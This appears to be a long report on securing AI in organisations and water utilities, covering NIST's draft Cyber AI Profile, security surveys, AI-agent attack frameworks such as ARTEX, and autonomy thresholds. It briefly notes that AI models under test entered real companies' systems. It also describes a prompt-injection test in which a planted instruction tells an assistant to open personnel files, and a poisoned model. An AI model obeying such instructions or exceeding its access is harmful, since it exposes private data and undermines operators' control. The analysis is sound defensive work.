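Senior executives were more optimistic. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if their company's IT systems were fully compromised. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded. Seven vendors also sponsored the research. The executives' confidence seems to be based on little testing, as only 14% reported routine technical checks.

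Practice seems to help, though the evidence is weak. Of the organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are estimates rather than measured recoveries, and well-run organisations may be more likely both to test and to recover quickly. Zorz also reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. If AI takes over routine work, fewer of their replacements will have learned to run the plant by hand.

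### Does isolation make AI useless?

Google's experience with its cooling system supports the objection that isolating AI removes much of its value. People who have to copy a model's recommendations into another system may do so late or stop doing it. A model that adjusts equipment every few minutes can also find savings that an operator making a few changes a day would miss.

The value lost to isolation depends on the task. A warning that a generator may fail in 30 days is just as useful if a person reads it the next morning, so one-way data flow takes away almost none of its value. The same is true of most forecasting and document searches. More value is lost when conditions change quickly and small corrections add up, as in data centre cooling.

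A 10% lower chlorine dose would save the utility 4 kilograms a day, which is little compared with the harm from one serious dosing error. If the utility still wanted automatic adjustment, it could run a small predictive model inside the plant and let it send the controller one number, within fixed limits. This wouldn't require a language model or a connection to the supplier's cloud.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that some old industrial systems can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. A plant owner with such a system can't rely on one-way data flow until it has rebuilt part of the plant. It can still deny a new AI system permission to change settings, because that requires no change to the old equipment.

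## Do organisations know how to secure AI? The NIST Cyber AI Profile and the surveys

Most organisations that use AI have a customer chatbot, a tool that summarises documents, or an AI feature that came with their accounting software, and no pumps or valves to protect. NIST is writing voluntary guidance for all of them. The first draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), came out on 16 December 2025. It assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and explains what AI changes.

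The draft follows version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These break down into 106 desired outcomes, such as keeping a list of hardware or training staff. Megas and colleagues consider each outcome from three angles, which they call focus areas:

- Secure means protecting the organisation's own AI systems, along with their data and suppliers.
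- Defend means using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts.
- Thwart means withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

The Cyber AI Profile gives each of the resulting 318 combinations a proposed priority from 1 (address first) to 3 ("foundational", which the profile says doesn't mean low). An inventory of data, for instance, has priority 1 for Secure and Defend but 3 for Thwart. Where NIST found nothing specific to AI, the profile says "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

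### Listing the AI systems

Outcome ID.AM-02, an up-to-date inventory of the software, services and systems that an organisation manages, has priority 2 for Secure. Megas and colleagues think the usual methods are enough, but warn that AI is increasingly built into existing products and can be hard to spot in software from another company.

The water utility's security team could start with purchase records and ask each supplier which of its products contain AI. It could then search network traffic for connections to known AI services, because staff may be using tools the utility did not buy. The draft also recommends separating the traffic of AI tools from that of people and ordinary automated processes, which would make the search easier.

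For each system, the team would record the supplier, the model's version, where it runs, what it reads, which keys it holds, what it can change and who is responsible for it. If a supplier announced that one version of a model was poisoned, the team could find every copy quickly. But the list goes out of date as soon as a routine update adds an AI feature, so the team has to ask suppliers again at each major update.

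The draft NIST Cyber AI Profile recommends recording models, keys, agents, data and permissions, but only in the Defend column, which covers AI used for security work. A team that read only the Secure column to protect an ordinary chatbot would miss the most useful advice.

### Limiting what an AI system can do

PR.AA-05 covers permissions, including the old security principles of least privilege (nobody gets more access than the job requires) and separation of duties (nobody can both make and approve a sensitive change). The profile gives it priority 1 for Secure because AI systems can behave unpredictably and may need their own rules.

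Suppose the utility has an assistant that answers questions about maintenance and drafts work orders. The security team gives the assistant its own account, which can read manuals and save drafts. The account can't approve a work order, open personnel files or reach the pump controllers.

The assistant also has to apply the permissions of whoever is asking. Otherwise a trainee could ask it to summarise a document the trainee isn't allowed to open. Megas and colleagues note that it is harder to guarantee these permissions with AI. An ordinary database query retrieves precisely specified records, but a system that searches by meaning may also return related material that nobody intended to share.

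The team would then test the limits, for example by editing a manual to include a hidden instruction for the assistant to open a personnel file. The file system should block the request even if the model follows the instruction. Every few months, the team would remove permissions the assistant no longer needed. The draft leaves the method to each organisation, so this is only one way to achieve the outcome.

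### A new name and an unfinished draft

NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". This is probably because of an executive order that President Trump issued on 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order directs federal agencies to replace the older term but applies the new one to everything that US law already defines as artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The profile therefore still covers ordinary AI, such as a simple model that predicts pump failures. The draft keeps its original title.

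A year after publishing the "initial preliminary" draft, NIST lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". It received more than 1,400 comments and has not yet released what it calls the initial public draft.

At a workshop in January 2026, participants supported the project but wanted more practical help, especially for small organisations. According to NIST, they asked for:

- more examples involving AI agents, which may need special treatment in all three focus areas
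- worked cases, including industrial control systems
- guidance on testing AI systems
- a format that users can filter and software can read, instead of long printed tables
- a clearer account of who is answerable when AI security fails.

They also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date. That conflicts with most of the other requests. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists both the profile's stability over time and the need for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes. NIST could resolve this by keeping the outcomes general and publishing the examples separately, so that it could replace them more often.

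The comments also showed confusion about the priorities. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session in April, NIST said it preferred to drop them. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that the rankings might clash with those in its guidance for particular industries, and that they would quickly go out of date. These are good reasons, but a two-person security team can't work on 106 outcomes at once, and without priorities it would have to decide where to begin, which it is poorly equipped to do.

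### What the surveys found

Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations already do this work. Nearly all the sponsors sell security products, advice or training, so they benefit from alarming results. The World Economic Forum produced its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. IBM, a security vendor, sponsored the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 breached organisations. Cisco, another vendor, surveyed 8,000 business and security leaders for its *2025 Cybersecurity Readiness Index*. ISACA ran the *2025 AI Pulse Poll* and ISC2 ran the *2025 Cybersecurity Workforce Study*; both are professional bodies that sell training and certificates.

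| Measure | Result | Survey and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them | 64%, up from 37% a year earlier | World Economic Forum, about 800 respondents |
| Aren't confident that they can detect unapproved AI | 60% | Cisco, 8,000 leaders |
| Regularly check for unapproved AI | 34% of those with an AI policy | IBM, drawn from 600 breached organisations |
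| Lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% of those that reported a breach of an AI model or application | IBM, about 78 organisations |
| Have a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28%, up from 15% a year earlier | ISACA, about 3,000 professionals |
| Name AI among the skills their security teams need most | 41% | ISC2, about 16,000 professionals |

The first row shows the clearest improvement, a rise of 27 percentage points. Differences between the two groups of respondents could explain some of the rise, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. The 64% combines the 40% of organisations that repeat their reviews with the 24% that check a tool only once. A single check provides little assurance, because the supplier can replace the underlying model a month later.

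Inventories are harder to measure, because an organisation can't count the systems it doesn't know about. Cisco's result and IBM's figure on audits are indirect evidence, but both suggest that many inventories are incomplete.

The evidence on skills is less encouraging. In ISC2's survey, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills shortages on their teams in 2025, up from 44% in 2024. The 41% who named AI as a skills need may have meant protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, or both, so the figure doesn't show how many teams lack the skills to secure a model.

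Most of these answers date from 2025, and the Forum's results show how much can change in a year. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them. A respondent may count a short questionnaire sent to a supplier as a security assessment.

### AI that nobody approved

One cause of the gap is "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. An employee can open a free chatbot and paste in a customer's complaint within a minute. The employer has no contract with the supplier, no record of what the employee shared, and no way to withdraw the employee's access when they change jobs.

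In ISACA's poll, 81% of respondents believed people in their organisation used AI whether or not it was allowed. One in five organisations in IBM's study reported a breach involving shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, because an organisation that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may also be careless in other ways.

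A ban is hard to enforce when everyone has a phone. Employers will probably do better by offering an approved tool that is good enough for most tasks, then blocking or investigating any unapproved use that remains. Staff also have less reason to hide what they use, which makes the inventory more accurate.

### Two teams with different skills

Few people have all the knowledge needed to secure a model. Security specialists know about stolen passwords, network logs and how to contain an intruder. Machine-learning engineers know how data affects a model and why its behaviour might change. If a model starts to give odd answers, the engineers may assume new data is the cause, while the security team sees no intruder and doesn't investigate.

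Megas and colleagues give an example that requires both kinds of knowledge. An AI system watches a network for attacks and keeps learning from daily activity. An intruder works out how to set off its alarm, then does so repeatedly without damaging anything. The system gradually learns that this behaviour is harmless and stops reporting it, so the intruder can start the real attack. A security analyst might notice only that false alarms have fallen, which looks like an improvement. Someone who understands how the system is trained would know to check new data before the system learns from it, or to turn off continuous learning.

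The two professions also read different things. Megas and colleagues note that new ways of manipulating a model are more likely to appear in AI journals than in the usual security news. A team could assign one person to follow that research, or have engineers and security staff review each important AI system together. Small organisations may employ neither profession and will then have to rely on their suppliers.

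### Where the supplier's duties end

When an organisation buys AI as a service, it shares the security work with its suppliers, often without a clear agreement about who does what. Suppose a hidden instruction in a manual makes the utility's assistant reveal a personnel file. The company that trained the model could have made it more resistant to such instructions. The company that built the assistant could have prevented text in documents from triggering actions. Only the utility could have decided not to give the assistant access to the personnel files.

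Responsibility was similarly divided in the Fireworks breach of October 2026. Fireworks had to guard the key that Cursor had issued to it, while Cursor could decide what the key gave access to and when it expired.

The Cyber AI Profile offers little help here. One of its outcomes, GV.SC-02, is that suppliers, customers and partners know their security roles. The Profile gives this outcome priority 3 in all three focus areas and says that standard practices apply. It adds only a suggestion to use an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. The draft does say elsewhere that AI makes organisations more dependent on suppliers. It also advises buyers to ensure that a supplier's training methods and data are "accessible and transparent", which a small utility can't demand from a large AI company.

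The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the work in more detail. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of security controls in 18 areas, with separate instructions for cloud companies, model developers, companies that connect models to other services, application builders and customers. For example, under the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the supplier hires qualified assessors for an annual independent assessment and documents what they find. The customer gets the report, looks for gaps that matter for its own use, raises them with the supplier, and tracks whether the supplier fixes serious problems.

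This is clearer than a contract that promises "appropriate security". It still depends on the supplier being willing to share its report, and an assessment of the supplier can't reveal that the customer gave an assistant too many permissions. The utility would therefore need one list of evidence to get from its supplier and another of settings to check itself.

### Too many frameworks

An organisation looking for advice will find several overlapping documents. For its outcome on permissions alone, the NIST draft refers to 12 controls in SP 800-53 and to material from MITRE, OWASP, the software company Databricks and the EU's cybersecurity agency, among others. However, the main frameworks have different purposes.

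MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of methods that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated against AI systems. OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. NIST is also developing control overlays that adapt SP 800-53 for ordinary users and developers of AI systems, much as the SL5 draft adapts it for the most sensitive models. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents.

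| Framework | What it is for | Who would mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Planning what a security programme should achieve | Security managers and executives |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Choosing and adapting specific controls | Staff who set up and assess systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Understanding how attacks work | Threat analysts and teams that test defences |
| OWASP's top ten | Avoiding common weaknesses in applications | Software developers |
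| Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | Dividing controls between suppliers and customers | Buyers, suppliers and auditors |

A large company could use all five without much contradiction, but for a small one, just reading them is a burden. Workshop participants asked for consistent terms so that different industries could understand each other, and the change from "AI" to "SI" makes consistency harder. Giella reports that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A company that sells to both the state and the federal government may therefore have to describe the same product in two ways.

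In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning that focuses on "Agentic SI Systems". It could meet part of the demand for guidance on agents, but readers of the profile will have to consult it separately.

### How far ordinary security goes

Many security specialists argue that AI needs less new guidance than all this suggests, because most incidents come from familiar mistakes such as weak access rules. IBM's finding that 97% of organisations whose AI was breached lacked proper access controls offers only limited support for this view. It covers only about 78 organisations, and the report doesn't establish how common the same weakness was among organisations whose AI wasn't breached. If 97% of those also lacked proper controls, the finding would not be evidence that the weakness caused the breaches.

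Individual incidents are better evidence for this view. Neither the first Fireworks breach nor the attack using a fake PyTorch component required any knowledge of how neural networks work. Misused internal credentials made the Fireworks breach possible, and the fake component was installed because an installation program checked the wrong place first.

The NIST draft also supports the argument. Seven of its ten supply-chain outcomes add nothing to standard practice for securing AI, and none of the ten adds anything for withstanding AI-assisted attacks. In the *Discussion Essay*, NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way for model weights as for any other stored data. Project participants consistently told the agency to build on existing practice instead of inventing a separate discipline.

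Some commenters objected that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" could hide real differences, citing the theft of weights, attacks through prompts and risks in training data. NIST proposed to replace the phrase with a statement that it had identified no considerations specific to AI. This avoids confusion about what counts as standard practice. But under NIST's preferred definition, the new wording still means that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI, within acceptable risk, so the objection still applies.

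Ordinary security works best against theft and unauthorised access. A company that limits permissions, protects its keys and keeps good logs will stop many attacks on AI without knowing much about AI. It will also limit the damage from some newer attacks, such as prompt injection.

It is much less effective when an AI system does harm within its permissions, as a poisoned model could by recommending the wrong chlorine dose. Access rules won't detect a bad recommendation and the logs will look normal, so someone has to check the recommendation itself. The security team needs help from both AI and water treatment specialists to do that.

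## The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 and the speed of defence

Ordinary security became harder in the autumn of 2026, when many attackers began using AI agents to look for weaknesses and break in. Their software, which security agencies call an "agentic offensive framework", connects a language model to standard hacking tools. A person sets a goal in plain language, and the agents plan and carry out the steps.

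The best known of these frameworks is ARTEX. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer released it publicly in July, saying it was for authorised security tests, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers, and one group can run several, so this figure does not measure the number of attackers.

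### How firmly AI's part is established

The strongest evidence comes from the United States. The FBI cites analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and it names specific campaigns. In one, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers compromised a cloud backup service from ConnectWise and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

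On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA responded to these incidents itself, so AI's part in them is well established, but their number is not public. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

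The FBI followed on 5 December with a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Based on victims' reports and the bureau's own investigations, it describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Typical signs of an AI agent include rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. However, an attack on a utility can fail to get in, or can reach its office network but not its pumps.

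*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the rise in AI-driven attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving the frameworks. AI's involvement is therefore fairly clear, but without a count nobody outside the agency can judge the size of the rise.

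Japan has much better figures on attacks but weaker evidence about AI's role in them. Its data protection regulator, 個人情報保護委員会, publishes monthly totals in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. Companies filed 166 reports of unauthorised access in April, 163 in May, 185 in June and 303 in September. They filed 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

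The fivefold rise in reports may overstate the rise in attacks. The regulator notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. The government's public warnings in early October may also have led more companies to check their systems. But reports were already increasing before October. Companies filed 1,264 from April to September, slightly more than the 1,256 filed in the whole previous fiscal year. Part of that growth came before ARTEX was available, so the tool can't explain all of it.

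The regulator's table doesn't mention AI. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that a separate body, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to investigate targets and break in. The attackers searched public web systems exhaustively and, once inside, stole personal data within a fairly short time. That pattern fits AI agents, but a skilled group using conventional automated tools could also produce much of it.

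The attacks on water systems in at least 12 US states are the weakest evidence of an AI-driven wave. Many of the devices had default passwords or none, so an attacker could get in without AI. The attackers may still have used AI, but the attacks alone don't show that they did.

Some disruption that autumn probably had nothing to do with these tools. In mid-November, the same week the FBI issued its first ARTEX alert, Microsoft 365 and several large US banks had outages, and the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to ARTEX, and engineers had already traced several of them to technical faults. AI models being tested also entered real companies' systems during 2026, but those incidents were separate from the criminal campaigns.

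### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC's most important finding is that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin reports that the agency believes good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA agrees that the frameworks change neither the attackers' techniques nor the weaknesses they target. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found several breaches that apparently resulted from inadequate basic protection, such as badly configured websites and software that no longer receives updates (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*).

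This is strong evidence against the idea that AI has made existing defences useless. It also fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without security fixes by 2027. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

A preventable attack may still be hard to prevent, because an organisation has to find every forgotten key and unprotected web service, while an intruder needs only one. The NCSC says that attackers can now find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation that used to escape harm despite a few such mistakes may no longer do so.

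AI agents can also combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own. 梅林 reports that attackers in Japan got in by linking several weaknesses that conventional assessments had rated as fairly low risk. Many security teams fix the most severe weaknesses first and leave the rest for months. The FBI therefore advises them to start with those that could give attackers a path to critical systems or sensitive data, instead of working down a general list of severity ratings.

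The agencies' evidence, too, covers only the attacks that defenders noticed, which may not be a fair sample of all AI-assisted attacks. According to the NCSC, attacks with these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. A quieter AI-assisted attack, or one that used a flaw nobody else knew about, would be less likely to appear in an agency's records.

### Measuring whether defenders keep pace

"Keeping pace" needs a definition that an organisation can test. A useful one starts with exposure, the time during which an attacker could use a particular weakness:

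exposure = date the repair is complete − date a usable attack exists

If the repair comes first, the exposure is zero. The repair is complete only when every affected machine has it, which may be long after the supplier publishes an update. The number of weaknesses open at any time also depends on how often new ones appear:

average number open = new weaknesses per year × average exposure in years

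A defender is keeping pace if this number stays level or falls. An organisation can take the repair dates from its own maintenance records. It will rarely know exactly when an attacker first had a usable attack, so it has to use the date of the first public report. The attacker may have had the attack earlier, so the measured exposure is a minimum.

Suppose 24 new weaknesses a year affect the water utility's office network and another 24 affect its plant. The office takes 14 days to install each update. The plant can install updates only during an annual shutdown, so an update that arrives at a random time waits half a year on average. The repair times and the number of weaknesses are illustrative.

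| Situation | Open in the office, on average | Open in the plant, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A usable attack exists on the day the update appears | 0.9 | 12 |
| A usable attack exists a week before the update | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| As in the first row, but with 48 new weaknesses a year | 1.8 | 24 |

Faster attackers affect the office much more than the plant. When the attack arrives a week earlier, the office's exposure rises by half but the plant's by only 4%, because the plant was already waiting months to install updates. If the number of new weaknesses doubles, the office can return to its old level of exposure by installing updates within seven days. The plant would have to shut down twice a year to do the same.

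Real figures from 2026 suggest that both attacks and the flow of repairs are speeding up. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (an administrator's powers or similar) in under three hours. At that pace, one attacker could complete 112 intrusions, one after another, in the office's 14 days.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. If they continued at that rate for a year and only 1% of the fixes mattered to the utility, Linux alone would account for 120 vulnerabilities a year. With the same repair times, the office would have between four and five of them open on average, and a plant that used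 Linux throughout would have 60.

The plant can put some of these weaknesses out of an attacker's reach before repairing them. If an update has to wait, CISA suggests disconnecting the device or protecting it in another way. If the utility blocked the network route to each vulnerable controller within two days, the plant's average would fall from 12 reachable weaknesses to about 0.1. The weaknesses would remain for anyone already inside the plant's network, so the utility should record blocked and repaired weaknesses separately.

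Some weaknesses can be fixed without waiting for a software update. A controller with a default password has been exposed since someone installed it, perhaps ten years ago, and engineers can often change the password without stopping the plant.

### Three hours to respond

An organisation with a short exposure can still suffer a break-in, so it also has to compare the time it takes to contain an intruder with the time the intruder needs to gain privileged access. An alarm that only office staff monitor would be almost useless against a three-hour attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday, because the intruder would have privileged access 59 hours before the staff returned at 8 a.m. on Monday.

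The FBI therefore recommends automating urgent steps, such as cancelling a stolen password or isolating a machine. Staff can review them afterwards. CISA wants organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out containment measures the organisation has already approved and tested.

Automatic containment may lock out an honest employee after a false alarm, and an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to disrupt the service. The utility could limit these risks by automating only the steps that would do little harm if triggered by mistake. For example, it could automate cutting the link between the office and the plant, because the controllers would keep dosing chlorine at their last set points. It would not automate switching off the controllers, because that would stop the dosing. The utility can find out whether it responds fast enough by staging an intrusion at an inconvenient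 hour and timing the response.

### Why attackers may gain more

ARTEX can use commercial models from US companies, but the FBI says that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the installations it describes. They are cheap, capable enough for attacks, and had no observable safeguards against such use. A US provider can close an attacker's account, but nobody can take back the models or copies of ARTEX that attackers have already downloaded.

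Automation also reduces the skill and labour an attack needs. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can now run complex operations against many targets at once. The NCSC says the tools inside the frameworks give a typical attacker nothing new. Both can be true, because the FBI is describing who can mount attacks and how many they can mount, while the NCSC is describing what an attack can do. A small web shop that was not worth hours of a skilled hacker's work may now be worth attacking if an agent can do it in minutes.

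The Japanese data are consistent with this. Of the 830 reports in early October, 588 concerned breaches affecting no more than 100,000 people, and the attacks had spread beyond online shops, their usual targets. However, small breaches also made up most of the reports in April, so their large share is not in itself a sign that attackers used AI.

The best-supported argument that AI favours attackers is that organisations are slow to repair flaws. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Each published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Organisations that install updates slowly may therefore be worse off for a while when suppliers repair more flaws.

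Old equipment makes this worse. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses in UK organisations that AI can now uncover. If a manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the exposure lasts until the owner replaces or isolates the device. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. CISA has already dealt with incidents at critical infrastructure organisations in the United States, so the British forecast may be too cautious, at least for office networks.

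The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders also can't copy the attackers' methods directly. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times and try again with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system harms the organisation it was meant to protect. David Chismon, an author of the NCSC's November post, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

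These attacks are noisy, which helps defenders, and existing tools have stopped some of them. The FBI notes that security software blocked attempts to move from one machine to others. But the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, and a noisy attack that takes three hours can still succeed if nobody is watching.

### Why defenders may gain more

A defender can give an AI tool the full configuration and source code of its systems, while an attacker has to guess which services exist and how they are configured. The frameworks began as testing tools, so an organisation can run similar software against its own network before an attacker does. The FBI and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office recommend continuous or automated testing.

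This advantage is smaller for a company that buys its software than for one that writes its own. The water utility can't read the code in a supplier's pump controller, and it can't repair a flaw there even if a test reveals one. With open-source software, attackers can read the code too. The owner's remaining advantage is knowing which machines run it and what those machines connect to.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up the discovery and repair of flaws. Horne said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, as well as the thousand or more in Linux. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation when he spoke on 3 November. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks three weeks later, but the attackers it described were using familiar weaknesses, so their attacks could increase without much use of the newly discovered flaws.

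In the long run, this could leave attackers fewer flaws to find, if developers remove old ones faster than they write new ones. That depends on the quality of new software, much of which AI now writes, and on how quickly users install it. So far the evidence is strongest for the supplier's part of the work. A supplier can finish a repair in a day, but a customer that can install it only during an annual shutdown still waits six months on average.

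Machine-checked proofs could prevent some flaws from reaching users. A proof establishes that a stated property holds for every input it covers, whereas an ordinary test runs the program only on selected inputs and may miss one that makes it fail. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Until recently, producing such proofs was far too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

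On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run one task at a time. This guarantee is valuable because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over programs.

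The proofs protect much less against the kind of attack that dominated the autumn. A library can be free of memory errors while the company using it leaves its administration page open to the internet. Developers could also prove that a program enforces its access rules, but someone has to get those rules right first, and a proof won't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The 123 verified libraries far exceed what people had verified by hand, but most organisations depend on thousands of other components, and they have to install the verified versions before they benefit.

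On the evidence so far, attackers have gained more than defenders in the short term. Their advantage comes mostly from slow repairs and neglected basic security, both of which defenders can change. The defenders' advantages are likely to matter more over several years, but some organisations will benefit much sooner than others.

### Who is keeping up

Large software suppliers are probably doing best. They have the source code, the staff and access to strong models, and they are repairing flaws faster than was possible a few years ago. Nobody outside these companies can say whether they are finding flaws faster than attackers are.

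Organisations with few systems open to the internet, quick updates and automatic containment are also in a reasonable position, judging mainly by the NCSC's finding about good practice. Direct evidence is scarce because the agencies describe successful attacks in far more detail than failed ones, and companies rarely announce that they have repelled an agent.

Size and money aren't enough to keep an organisation secure. CISA's incidents include some at federal agencies, and ARTEX was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission. Large organisations accumulate old websites and supplier connections that no single team looks after, and the FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding them.

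Many smaller companies are falling behind. They run public websites or apps, often through contractors, and many were already short of security staff. The most useful improvements for them are inexpensive, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and taking unused administration pages offline. A cloud provider that updates its customers' systems automatically can shorten their exposure more than most could on their own, though a breach at that provider would affect them all.

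Water utilities and other plants with old equipment are in the worst position. They can't update fast enough to keep up with attackers, and few have shown that they can operate manually for long. Their best chance is to keep attackers from reaching the equipment. A single utility may keep pace in its office network but fall behind in its plant, where the list of unrepaired flaws grows as suppliers get better at finding them.

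## When an AI system may act without human approval: run-time assurance

An attack that takes three hours leaves little time to ask a person for permission. Google's data centre operators also found that applying an AI's cooling recommendations by hand took too much effort. Both are reasons to let an AI system act by itself. How much this would change depends on what happens when nobody responds to a request for approval. For example, the water utility's AI might request approval to speed up a pump at 3 a.m. while the operator on duty is asleep.

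| Degree of autonomy | What the AI does | What the pump does while the operator sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Displays a recommended speed | Stays as it was |
| Action after approval | Prepares the command and waits for the operator to confirm it | Stays as it was |
| Action under supervision | Announces the command and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it | Speeds up |
| Action alone | Carries out the command and records it | Speeds up |

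The biggest step is from requiring an operator's approval to giving the operator only a veto, because the system then acts unless the operator objects. A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. If the pressure in a pipe can reach a dangerous level in eight seconds, an operator watching several screens has no real chance to do so.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), described a similar scale in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators. At Level 0, AI only gathers and analyses information. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it works in real time with little or no human intervention. An organisation can choose a different level for each task, so the utility might let an AI set pump speeds on its own but only advise on chlorine.

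### Why a clean record is not enough

The obvious way for an AI system to earn autonomy is to run for a long time without a dangerous mistake. If such failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Engineers can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so after T clean hours:

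95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function in continuous use, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. The table shows how much failure-free operation it would take to demonstrate that a function meets each limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Clean hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
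|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Commercial aviation is stricter still. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would require 1,000 aircraft to fly non-stop for about 340 years.

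These figures also assume no dangerous failures during the test. A single one raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ T, so the SIL 3 test would need 47 million hours instead of 30 million. Finishing even the shorter test in 3.4 years would mean running 1,000 unproven systems on real pumps to find out whether they were safe. Simulated pumps could run faster and harm nobody, but a simulation includes only the situations its programmers thought of.

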